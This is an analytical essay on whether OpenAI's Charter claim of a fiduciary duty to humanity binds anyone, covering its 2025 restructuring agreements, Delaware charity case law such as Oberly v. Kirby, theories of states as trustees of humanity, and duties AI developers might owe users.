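# Fiduciary duty to humanity in nonprofit-controlled AI labs

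## What is a fiduciary duty, and what have AI labs promised humanity?

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) describe their work as a benefit to humanity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made this claim in legal terms. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and in 2018 it wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a large business with outside shareholders. Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the Charter's statement obliges anyone to do anything. The answer depends partly on what a fiduciary is and partly on which of OpenAI's many statements about itself have legal force.

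### Fiduciaries and beneficiaries

A fiduciary holds power over another's affairs and must use it for that other's benefit, or for a set purpose. For example, a trustee might look after an inheritance for an eight-year-old child, who is the beneficiary. The trustee controls how the money is invested and spent, and the child could not tell whether the trustee was doing this well. Because the child cannot protect herself, the law puts duties on the trustee. The trustee may not lend the money to her own business on easy terms, even if she intends to repay it. She must look into an investment before making it and monitor it afterwards. And if the will sets the money aside for schooling, she may not spend it on a boat, even if the child wants one.

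The directors of a nonprofit owe similar duties, which lawyers call loyalty, care and obedience. Loyalty means avoiding self-interest, care means deciding with diligence, and obedience means keeping to the organisation's purpose. Some lawyers treat obedience as part of loyalty. For a charity, this classification matters less than the duty itself, because a charity often has no single beneficiary and its directors serve its purpose instead.

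Courts can read loyalty very strictly. In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) measures OpenAI's claim against *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a 1928 New York case. Meinhard and Salmon had joined to lease and develop a property. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon had breached his duty, even though he had stolen nothing from the existing venture, because the offer came to him through the venture and he should have disclosed it and let Meinhard share in it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a fiduciary owes "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", a line American lawyers have quoted ever since.

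### Whom directors serve

Company directors are fiduciaries too, but the corporate form determines whom or what they serve. Suppose a lab has a new model ready for sale, and its engineers ask for three more months of testing. The lab would lose $500 million in revenue by waiting.

A nonprofit's directors serve its charitable purpose, which is the public-serving aim stated in its founding documents. The law ties the organisation's assets to that purpose. A nonprofit has no owners and may not pay out its earnings to private people. Its board would ask whether the delay advances the purpose, and would count the $500 million only as money the nonprofit could have spent on that purpose.

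An ordinary company's directors serve the company and its shareholders. They might well choose the delay, since a dangerous product can bring lawsuits and drive customers away, but they would have to justify it as good for the business.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected. Delaware, where OpenAI and many other American companies incorporate, does not require directors to put any of these first, and Latsonas points out that its courts have not yet defined what the balance requires. A PBC board could therefore reasonably defend either ordering the delay or refusing it. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company that is itself a PBC, told Latsonas that PBC boards have a great deal of discretion. He worried that the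 form makes their fiduciary duties ambiguous, so that a board can cite whichever aim suits it and avoid real scrutiny.

OpenAI now combines two of these forms. The Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, a PBC that has run the business since October 2025. The balancing rule has one large exception. Under terms that California's and Delaware's attorneys general obtained that month, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. If the three months of testing counted as such an issue, the directors could consider the $500 million only to the extent that it affected the mission.

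### Which texts bind

Founders create a Delaware corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state. The certificate sets the corporation's purpose, and directors who act against the certificate act unlawfully. American lawyers often call this document the "charter", but the OpenAI Charter is a separate page of principles that OpenAI wrote and published on its website, and did not file with any authority.

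In the nonprofit's 2015 certificate, which Latsonas quotes, the founders stated that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". They made its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its research purpose and barred directors and other private persons from benefiting from its income or assets. These clauses have legal consequences that no mission statement has. Directors cannot take the assets for themselves, even if they believe they would do more good with them.

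The 2025 restructuring added further binding text. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the nonprofit keeps the mission in its certificate, and OpenAI Group has the same mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that monitors the restructuring, confirms that OpenAI Group's certificate contains the mission as its public benefit. OpenAI Group cannot amend that clause without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents.

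The memorandum also contains the nearest thing to a legal version of the Charter's sentence. It records an agreement that the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, to the mission and to the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries". They must further the mission and act with loyalty and care, which amounts to the three traditional duties with obedience listed first. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and the state's attorney general as their representative. The memorandum's wording is narrower than the Charter's. It covers the directors of the nonprofit, where the Charter has an undefined "our", and it describes their duties "in accordance with Delaware law". On its face, the clause restates duties that the law already recognises and creates no new one.

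The Charter had no comparable standing before 2025 and has gained only modest standing since. In the California memorandum, OpenAI Group undertakes to "publish" the Charter, which the parties describe as the principles that the company "will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware announcement is worded more strongly, and lists OpenAI Group "using" the Charter's principles among the commitments. OpenAI Group would plainly break the California agreement if it took the Charter down. It is much less clear whether it would break any commitment by leaving the Charter up and ignoring it, and the answer may depend on how a court reads the memorandum's descriptive clause. The memorandum also doesn't require OpenAI to notify the attorney general before it edits the Charter, whereas the Foundation must give notice before it consents to a change in OpenAI Group's certified mission.

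Other labs have made similar promises in documents with different legal force. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares two of them with OpenAI's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a PBC, and the public benefit in its certificate of incorporation is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Because this clause is in the certificate, Anthropic's directors must weigh it alongside shareholders' returns. Google DeepMind's mission is worded similarly, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". But DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company, and the mission appears only on its "About" page, so it gives Alphabet's directors no new duty.

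Judges may still treat a statement of intent as evidence of how an organisation understood its own purpose, or of what it led donors to expect, but the certificate takes precedence.

### The Charter's sentence, read closely

The sentence on fiduciary duty is seven words long, and most of the difficulty lies in two of them.

The Charter's sentence "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" does not specify who owes the duty. "Our" refers to the organisation as a whole, but a corporation's fiduciaries are usually its directors and senior officers, who owe their duties to the corporation. This difference mattered little in 2018, when the organisation was a nonprofit, because directors who served its purpose would have been serving humanity's benefit anyway. OpenAI Group now has to publish the same sentence, but its directors must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests,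 except on safety and security. The sentence would be wrong as a description of those directors' legal position.

The word "primary" implies that OpenAI has other duties, but OpenAI did not name them or explain how to rank them. A trustee's duty to the child has no such qualifier, and nobody else may benefit from the trust's money at the child's expense. On a strict reading of "primary", humanity's interest prevails in every conflict, however small its stake and however large the loss to employees or investors. On a looser reading, humanity's interest counts the most, but large enough interests on the other side could still outweigh it. The looser reading would leave OpenAI in nearly the same position as a PBC.

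The next sentence in the Charter fits the looser reading better. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to "always diligently act to minimize" conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders "that could compromise broad benefit". A trustee must ordinarily avoid conflicts, or obtain the beneficiary's informed consent to them. OpenAI promised only to reduce them, and only those that threatened broad benefit. This was realistic for an organisation about to raise billions of dollars, but it falls some way short of Cardozo's standard. It also leaves out a conflict that could exist even if no individual had one, because OpenAI as an institution may want to grow and win even where humanity would be better off if it did not.

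Another commitment in the Charter addresses that conflict, and it resembles a fiduciary duty more closely than anything else in the document. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. OpenAI thus promised to give up, for its beneficiary's sake, perhaps the most valuable opportunity in its industry, whereas Salmon wrongly kept a valuable opportunity for himself. But the commitment is easy to escape, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI, and it left the specifics to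 "case-by-case agreements".

Latsonas doubts that a duty as broad as one to humanity can "constrain, discipline, or bind at all". This objection is strongest against the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" when it is read alone. In the Charter, that sentence appears under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", directly after a more definite commitment to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Reasonable people would disagree about what counts as undue, but their disagreement would be about something OpenAI had or had not done.

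### How the mission's wording has moved

American charities file an annual form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, that includes a short mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University who studies nonprofit accountability, compared OpenAI's recent filings (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He found that the word "safely" no longer appeared in the filing for 2024, which OpenAI submitted in late 2025. The table lists his findings alongside OpenAI's other statements of its aim.

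| Document | OpenAI's statement of its aim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Application for tax exemption, 2016 | To advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | Lévesque |
| Charter, 2018 | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | OpenAI |
| IRS filings for 2022 and 2023 | To build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Ebrahim |
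| IRS filing for 2024 | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Ebrahim |

Ebrahim reads the change as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. The order of events in the table weakens that reading. The filing for 2024 uses the Charter's mission sentence, which OpenAI had used since 2018 and which never contained the word "safely". Safety appears in the Charter's next sentence, where OpenAI commits to trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI therefore replaced one existing wording with another, which is weak evidence that its priorities changed.

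OpenAI also deleted the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a change that deserves more attention than it has had. The phrase described a nonprofit with no investors to satisfy. It had been a poor fit since 2019, when OpenAI began to take investors' money in exchange for capped profits. By the time OpenAI submitted the new filing, it had agreed to a structure with ordinary shareholders and no cap, so the old phrase would have been hard to defend. Removing it made the form more accurate, but that does not mean the changes to OpenAI's structure were improvements.

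Ebrahim argues that if the mission does not mention safety, it will be hard to hold either board to account for it. The OpenAI Foundation's website gives the same short sentence today, without "safely". However, the Delaware Department of Justice described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, and it would make little sense for directors to decide safety issues by the mission alone if safety were not part of it. An IRS form also does not amend a certificate of incorporation. Still, a director could use the short sentence to argue that safety was one consideration among many, and an explicit mention of safety in the certificate would be better protection than an official's description of the mission.

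### The principles of 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published new principles under its chief executive's name. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the Charter or any fiduciary duty.

The Charter's concern about undue concentration of power remains, now as a promise to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". Altman also added that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not rest with AI labs alone, which the Charter does not say. But Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the two documents for Euronews and found no trace of the commitment to step aside for a rival. Altman instead expected "periods" in which OpenAI would need to collaborate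 with governments and other AGI efforts until they had solved serious safety problems. Such collaboration could involve a pause, but it does not require OpenAI to give up the race.

The principles also differ from the Charter in describing people mostly as users, rather than as beneficiaries on whose behalf OpenAI acts. OpenAI's goal in the principles is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" and let them pursue their own ends with it. This is an attractive answer to the charge of paternalism, but it is a less demanding standard for OpenAI, since a company can meet much of it by selling its product widely.

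The evidence suggests that OpenAI's April principles did not replace the Charter, although Desmarais treated them as an update to it. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, but he did not say that the new ones replaced the Charter. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the same wording as in an earlier archived copy, and OpenAI Group could not have withdrawn it without breaking the California memorandum. Of the two documents, the 2025 agreements mention only the Charter.

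In everyday use, though, OpenAI now favours the newer language. Its June 2026 policy agenda describes its work as "guided by five core principles", which are those on the April list (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, opens with a "core belief" that AI should maximise human empowerment and leave people in control of the future. Not For Private Gain (2026) reads the 2025 agreements as requiring OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as its working principles. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm, in its first annual report on the mission, that it still stands by the commitment to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it, and to describe how it has prepared to do so.

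## Can a fiduciary duty be owed to all of humanity?

OpenAI could stand by every word of its Charter and still have promised something that has no place in law. A trustee who looks after a child's inheritance knows who the child is. Humanity has about eight billion members, most of whom have had no dealings with OpenAI, and it is not obvious that anyone can be a fiduciary for all of them. The argument that a leading lab is one goes like this:

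1. Whoever holds discretionary power over other people's important interests, and has undertaken to use it for them, owes them loyalty.
2. A leading AI lab holds such power over everyone.
3. The lab has undertaken to use that power for everyone's benefit.
4. So the lab owes everyone loyalty.

### Power and undertaking

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, draws on the work of legal scholars to explain when a relationship becomes fiduciary. One party has discretion over interests central to another's welfare and has undertaken, openly or by implication, to act for that other party, who reasonably relies on the undertaking. Legal scholars would mostly accept this rule. Discretion alone isn't enough, since an employer has a great deal of it over an employee's livelihood but is not normally the employee's fiduciary.

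*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out an economic rationale for fiduciary duties alongside the moral one. A client cannot write a contract that covers every choice an expert will make, so courts fill the gaps with duties of loyalty and care, on the theory that the two sides would have agreed to them if bargaining cost nothing. This rationale does little to support a duty to humanity, since most people have no contract with a lab for a court to complete.

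The claim that a lab holds power over everyone rests largely on what OpenAI's own people have said. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, collects their statements. Altman said in 2020 that a successful lab might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have this. OpenAI warned on its website that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world". The people making these predictions have reasons to make their work sound momentous, but the predictions could still be right.

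A lab's power over humanity would still be an unusual kind for a fiduciary to hold. Miller and Gold (2015), in *Fiduciary Governance*, describe fiduciaries as people who exercise legal powers granted to them. A trustee can sell a child's shares, and a lawyer can settle a client's case. OpenAI can change people's lives through what it builds, but it cannot sell their houses or sign contracts in their names. The owner of a dam has similar power over the town below it, but the town relies on safety rules and negligence law for protection, and nobody thinks the owner is its trustee. A lab's power over everyone therefore does little to make it a fiduciary, and the argument depends heavily on the undertaking.

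The evidence for an undertaking is good. It includes the Charter and Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023, which Not for Private Gain quotes at length. He said that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors", and that each director must perform their fiduciary duties in furtherance of its mission. OpenAI also announced in 2019 that all investors and employees signed agreements putting its obligation to the Charter first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

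Reliance is harder to find. Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million as a nonprofit, and former employees have said in a court filing that it used its purpose to attract and keep talent. Both groups acted on the promise, but a farmer who has never heard of OpenAI did not. A defender of the argument could answer that the public relied on the promise through its institutions, such as the tax authorities, which exempted OpenAI as a charity. This reliance is weaker than a client's, and it supports a duty to run the charity properly more than a duty to each person on Earth.

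### Entrustment, conflict and consent

Many beneficiaries of fiduciary duties never entrusted anything to the fiduciary. A child's inheritance may come from a dead relative, through a trust the child may not have known existed. Miller and Gold point out that a fiduciary's authority can come from a benefactor instead of the beneficiary, and that parents get theirs from the law. Humanity never entrusted anything to OpenAI in the way that patients trust doctors with their bodies or clients trust advisers with their money, but that does not by itself rule out a fiduciary duty to humanity.

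The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent draws on Kant to argue that parents owe their child a duty because they brought it into the world helpless and without its consent. One could argue similarly that a lab owes everyone protection because it exposes them to a technology without asking them.

Companies that make I-beams and chemicals also expose strangers to risk, however, so this reasoning would make every hazardous business a fiduciary. In the family and trust cases, someone with the right to confer authority did so. OpenAI's donors and the state of Delaware also conferred authority on the nonprofit's board, but only over the nonprofit's own money, shares and research. That authority can support a fiduciary duty about how the board uses those assets, but it cannot make the board a guardian of all humanity.

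People's interests also conflict. Cheap machine translation helps a patient who falls ill abroad but takes work from translators. If a lab publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it will help criminals as well as universities that could not afford to train a model themselves. Trustees face such conflicts too. If a will gives a widow the income from a fund for life and leaves the capital to her stepchildren, she would benefit more from high-interest bonds, while they would prefer shares that grow slowly and pay no dividend.

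Trust law handles conflicts between beneficiaries with a duty of impartiality, which also applies to company directors. Benthall and Shekman explain that this duty does not require the fiduciary to treat every beneficiary equally. For example, a trustee may favour a widow in one decision and her stepchildren in another, so long as neither self-interest nor favouritism affects how the trustee weighs their interests.

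A lab's board could easily follow part of the duty of impartiality. If it chose a release date to suit its largest investor, it would have acted for the wrong reason, even if the date proved good for everyone else. But the comparison with a trustee is limited, because a trustee has a will that names the beneficiaries, specifies what each of them gets and concerns a single fund. No document specifies how to divide AGI's benefits between, say, a translator and a patient. Their interests in AGI could extend to almost everything in their lives, and many of the people affected are not yet alive. Impartiality requires a lab to disregard its own interest but gives it little help in weighing other people's interests against each other.

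Consent is a more practical problem, because fiduciaries normally rely on it to be released from strict loyalty. Salmon could have kept his new lease if Meinhard had known about it and agreed. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court summarised the state's trust law as allowing a trustee's self-interested deal to survive a beneficiary's challenge only if it was fair and the beneficiaries consented after full disclosure. OpenAI has many conflicts of interest, since its employees and investors gain when the business grows. Humanity has no way to give informed consent, so if that were the only way to excuse these conflicts, they could never be excused.

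Charities have had this problem for centuries. The court observed in a footnote that nobody can precisely identify a charitable trust's beneficiaries, so nobody can obtain their approval. It compared them to people who lack the legal capacity to decide for themselves, such as young children. A judge may approve a deal that involves a conflict of interest for such people if it is in their best interests. The attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries but isn't one of them, so he has no final power to approve or cancel such a deal. If he challenges it, the trustees must prove that it served the beneficiaries.

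For charities set up as corporations, like OpenAI's nonprofit, the court accepted approval by independent directors or by a judge. It added that an attorney general who does not challenge a conflicted deal would "effectively ratify it on behalf of the beneficiaries". The law therefore replaces consent with a neutral person's judgment or, in some cases, an official's failure to object. This is workable but far from consent. Only roughly one person in 8,000 worldwide lives in Delaware and can vote for the state's attorney general, whose failure to object would count as ratification on behalf of everyone else.

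In a 2025 memorandum, the California Attorney General agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, but only on the basis of information that OpenAI had supplied and asserted to be true. The memorandum also states that he "reserves all rights and waives none".

### A duty to a purpose

Most of these difficulties come from treating humanity as a beneficiary, like the child. Miller and Gold argue that many fiduciaries have no beneficiary. They distinguish service mandates, under which a fiduciary looks after the interests of particular people, from governance mandates, under which a fiduciary pursues an abstract purpose. They define a beneficiary as an identifiable person, or a member of an identifiable group, whose interests the mandate protects by giving them rights or powers of their own. Someone who merely stands to gain is not a beneficiary.

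A private trust needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify, so a private trust for an indefinite class of people ordinarily fails. A charitable trust, by contrast, fails if its founder meant it to benefit specific people. For example, a private trust "for the benefit of humanity" would probably be invalid. Money given in trust "to prevent river blindness" would create a valid charitable trust, although no patient could sue for medicine from it.

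The purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit, as quoted from its certificate of incorporation by the nonprofit law specialist Rose Chan Loui in *ProMarket* in 2025, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. The certificate is binding, but its sentence on efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology" states only that the nonprofit "may" support them. Delaware has accepted charities with comparably wide aims. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose trusteeship was at issue in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), was founded in 1953 to advance scientific knowledge and apply it "to the improvement of the lot of mankind".

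If the directors owe their duty to this purpose, humanity does not have to entrust anything to them. The duty also survives as people die and others take their place, whereas a private trust ends when its last beneficiary dies. Conflicts between people's interests remain, but they become questions about what the purpose requires. Miller and Gold add that when a benefactor creates a mandate for a group's benefit, the fiduciary may act for the group's good but has no authority to decide for its members. If he represents anyone, it is the benefactor. OpenAI's board can therefore pursue humanity's benefit without claiming to speak for humanity, but it cannot answer a critic by saying that it decided in humanity's name.

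A duty to a purpose is less secure than a duty to a child, because a purpose can be changed. American law on charitable corporations borrowed heavily from business law, and it often lets a board amend the organisation's purpose. Katz (2005), in *Mission Accountability in Charitable Corporations*, noted that accountability to the mission may therefore seem empty in a charity that has neither members nor donors. Chan Loui describes a much stricter rule for assets already devoted to a purpose. To redirect them, a charity needs a court's permission and must show that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The new purpose must also be reasonably close to the old one. A nineteenth-century trust for retired streetcar horses meets that test easily. OpenAI would have struggled to meet it, because it is still possible to try to make AGI benefit humanity.

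The California memorandum protects the nonprofit's purpose somewhat indirectly. It specifies the mission in the nonprofit's certificate only "as of" the restructuring, and it does not list a later change to that certificate among the events that require notice to the attorney general. But OpenAI Group must have the same mission as the nonprofit, so the nonprofit could not change its own mission without also changing OpenAI Group's, which does require notice.

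### Oberly v. Kirby

*Oberly* remains the most useful case on the duties of charity directors in Delaware, and it began as a family quarrel. Fred M. Kirby founded a charitable corporation in 1931, and by 1985 his grandson Fred ran it, with three siblings on the board. About 80% of the charity's assets were shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred also chaired and in which all four siblings held large stakes. Federal tax law required the charity to sell most of these shares by 1986 or pay an extra tax. The directors swapped them with Alleghany for shares in American Express, at market prices, which saved Alleghany about $26 million in tax. The lawyer who negotiated for the charity had no authority to look for another buyer.

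Delaware's attorney general argued that the siblings had been on both sides of the deal and that the court should judge them by the strict rules for trustees. The Delaware Supreme Court refused because Kirby had chosen to endow a corporation instead of a trust, so the more flexible rules of corporate law applied. Under those rules, a deal in which every director has an interest can stand if the directors show that both the price and the bargaining were entirely fair. The court held that both were, mainly because any other buyer would have wanted a discount.

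It also recognised that those who control a charity, unlike ordinary business directors, have a "special duty" to further its aims and keep its assets safe. If they create a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the aims, or put the assets at risk, their act is ultra vires, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. If the threat is clear enough, even approval by directors with no stake in the deal cannot make the act binding.

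The rest of the judgment shows how little this duty protects anyone other than the charity. Fred had secretly made his wife and children the foundation's members, with the power to elect its directors, and together they removed his siblings from the board. The court accepted that he had been deceitful but found no ground to remove him, because he owed his fellow directors no fiduciary duty and neither the foundation nor its beneficiaries had lost money. He had also violated the certificate by spending eleven years as the only member when it required three, but that claim was moot because he had since filled the vacancies.

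For a lab, the *Oberly* test works best on money and control. If the OpenAI Foundation's directors sold its stake in OpenAI Group for half its value, the threat to the Foundation's assets would be obvious. In its April 2025 letter, Not for Private Gain used the same passage to argue that the nonprofit could not lawfully give up control of the business. OpenAI later agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, so the attorneys general never had to decide whether the argument was right.

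The test works less well on the decisions that might matter most to humanity. Suppose the directors allow the release of a model that some of their safety staff think has a 1-in-500 chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The directors have studied the risk and believe the model's medical uses outweigh it. Other experts disagree with both sides about the number. It would be hard to call this threat "palpable and identifiable", and *Oberly* also holds that courts cannot second-guess the wisdom of charity directors' facially valid decisions. I think a court would very probably not intervene.

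### To whom the nonprofit's directors answer

The court in *Oberly* said that directors have a duty to advance the charity's goals and must manage the foundation on behalf of its beneficiaries. The California Attorney General's memorandum combines these ideas when it lists the nonprofit, the mission and the "public beneficiaries" as those to which directors owe duties. The list is coherent in light of *Oberly*, since the nonprofit is the legal body that directors run and the mission is the purpose they must use it to pursue. The public beneficiaries are the people on whose behalf an attorney general can complain, though the clause does not itself give any of them a right to sue.

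What is good for the mission could be bad for the nonprofit as an institution. For example, the directors might conclude that humanity would be better off if OpenAI gave its research to a safer rival and shrank to a tenth of its size. The memorandum's next sentence favours the mission, since it requires the directors to act "in support and furtherance" of it. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training that treats the mission, not "private or other interests", as the object of their duties. This is largely accurate for the Foundation's board, but on OpenAI Group's board the same people must also weigh shareholders' returns, except on safety and security.

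The memorandum never defines "public beneficiaries". Delaware's attorney general named all of humanity as the beneficiary, but the California text states that the nonprofit's charitable assets in California "benefit the People of California", and OpenAI promised to keep both organisations' headquarters in the state. A trustee who favoured the beneficiaries living nearest to her would breach her duty of impartiality. The parties avoided an open contradiction by making the headquarters promise subject to the board's ability to advance the mission.

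### States as trustees of humanity

Some international lawyers have argued that states are fiduciaries for humanity. The role suits a state better than a company because a state holds legal power over people who never agreed to it.

Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) argue in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* that a state's authority arises from its responsibility to respect, protect and fulfil its people's human rights. They reject the older view that sovereignty is an autonomy states simply possess. If they are right, a fiduciary for humanity need not serve eight billion people at once, because each state would owe its duty largely to the people it governs.

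In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2011), Eyal Benvenisti argues that a state is a trustee for humanity at large as well as for its own citizens. When its policies may affect foreigners, it should take their interests into account, even if no treaty obliges it to. In a 2013 article with the same main title, he compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. He thinks the comparison no longer fits because countries now depend on one another so much.

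Benvenisti's proposed duty is much weaker than the Charter's. It requires a state to consider outsiders, whereas OpenAI called its duty to humanity "primary". A weaker duty might suit a lab better, since the lab could meet it by finding out how a decision would affect outsiders and hearing their objections before making it. The language of trusteeship has gained some official standing. Benvenisti reports in *Trustees of Humanity* (2026) that the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when it discussed fairness between generations in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. He reads the opinion as supporting his theory in several respects. But the court was discussing states' climate obligations, which does not make private companies trustees.

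Another difficulty for the theory is that rulers have often invoked "humanity" to disguise colonial rule and other illegitimate interventions. A contribution to Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013) acknowledges this history, but replies that Benvenisti's trusteeship invites foreigners to have a voice in the decisions that affect them and doesn't license one state to interfere in another. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2018) similarly pair their fiduciary standard with a prohibition on unilateralism. A lab that appoints itself humanity's fiduciary and decides alone what the duty requires is hard to reconcile with either position. Good intentions would not resolve this, because the objection is to one party deciding for everyone else.

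Other scholars object to extending the private-law model beyond private law. In *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, Bray and Miller criticize attempts to read the American constitution as a fiduciary document, and warn that the idea's "convenience and malleability" should make lawyers wary. They build on the work of Seth Davis, who argued in 2014 that public officials differ from private fiduciaries partly because they do not serve a discrete class of beneficiaries. This is a strong objection to the Charter's sentence if the duty is owed to eight billion individuals, but a much weaker one to the nonprofit directors' duty, since charity law stopped requiring a discrete class long ago.

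Leib and Galoob, in *Fiduciary Political Theory*, offer a more precise test. They argue that fiduciary theory works only where the demands that distinguish fiduciary norms from contract and criminal law make sense. A fiduciary must deliberate as well as behave in a certain way, act for the right reasons, and seek out and respond to new information about her beneficiaries' interests. A contractor who builds a sound wall has kept his contract whatever he was thinking, but a trustee who makes a good investment to please her brother-in-law has still done something wrong.

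OpenAI's arrangements do fairly well on the first of these demands. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, a rule that governs how they deliberate but leaves the decision to them. A small board that keeps minutes and has advisers can follow such a rule more easily than a whole state can. The demand for new information is harder to meet. A trustee can telephone a beneficiary, but a lab's directors would need some way to learn what billions of people need, and the memorandum does not require them to have one.

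### Duties to users

OpenAI's April 2026 principles describe people mostly as users, and a duty to users, which Lange defends, would be much easier to establish than a duty to humanity. A developer controls how its assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. People who use the assistant for months disclose a lot and come to rely on it, but they can't inspect its training or check whose interests it serves. Lange finds the developer's undertaking in the product itself, because an assistant designed to seem attentive and concerned for its user invites reliance, and the developer can't cancel that invitation in its terms of service.

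Lange derives duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty has the greatest commercial consequences. A developer that trains its assistant partly to keep people talking has a conflict of interest, and is in breach even if no user is harmed. It must eliminate the conflict, or neutralise it by insulating the staff who make decisions about users from those responsible for engagement. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. Lange applies these duties only to extended use of assistants that a developer hosts and maintains, not to models that people run on their own computers. He leaves conflicts between users for later work.

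Lange's premises are far more plausible for users than for humanity, because users are identifiable people who have relied on something. But a duty to users leaves out everybody else, such as a translator who loses her job to an AI system she has never used.

The two duties can also conflict. In a hypothetical case, a security consultant has worked with an AI assistant every day for eight months. A hospital hires her to test its infusion pumps, and she asks the assistant to write a working attack on a flaw she has found. Her purpose is honest, and she will lose a $40,000 contract if she misses the deadline. But the same code would work on the same pumps in thousands of other hospitals, and the developer cannot reliably tell her request from a criminal's.

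Lange's duty of loyalty forbids a developer to subordinate the user's interests to its own or to those of third parties. Patients in other hospitals are third parties, so the duty, taken literally, favours writing the code, whereas a duty to humanity favours refusing. Ordinary fiduciary law already softens loyalty. Miller (2021), in *The Morality of Fiduciary Law*, counts the interests of third parties and the public among the considerations that shape what fiduciaries may do, and a lawyer may not forge evidence even to help her client. But this only deals with clients who want something wrongful, and the consultant wants nothing wrongful.

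A developer with both duties has to rank them, and the word "primary" in the Charter would put humanity first. The developer would still owe something to the consultant. Candour requires it to have the assistant refuse openly, so that she can look for help elsewhere, rather than give her code with a hidden fault. The developer could also set up a way for security professionals to prove who they are and what they have permission to test. That would take time and money, but it would let the developer help her at much less risk to the patients.

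## What would count as benefiting all of humanity?

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission, they need a way to tell whether a decision advances it. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" does not provide one, and other organisations' wording is no more exact. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of AI ethics guidelines from around the world, found that the guidelines often mentioned doing good but rarely defined it. The guidelines also differed about who should benefit. Some named customers, and others named "everyone", "humanity" or "all sentient creatures".

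Suppose a lab has finished a new model. If it releases the model now, 5 billion people will each gain 2 units of well-being and 3 billion will each lose 1 unit, mostly because they will earn less. If it waits and improves the model, all 8 billion people will each gain half a unit. If the rest of an average person's life lasts 40 years and is worth 1,000 units, one unit is worth about two weeks of life.

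### Five readings of the mission

The simplest reading is that the gains must exceed the losses. Release brings gains of 10 billion units and losses of 3 billion, for a net gain of 7 billion, while waiting brings a net gain of 4 billion. Both benefit humanity in this sense, but release benefits it more. "Humanity as a whole", the phrase in OpenAI's 2016 tax application, fits this reading well. But the net gain would be the same whether 3 billion people lost 1 unit each or release killed 3 million people, each losing 1,000 units. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, mention this kind of trade-off between people as a common objection to maximising total welfare.

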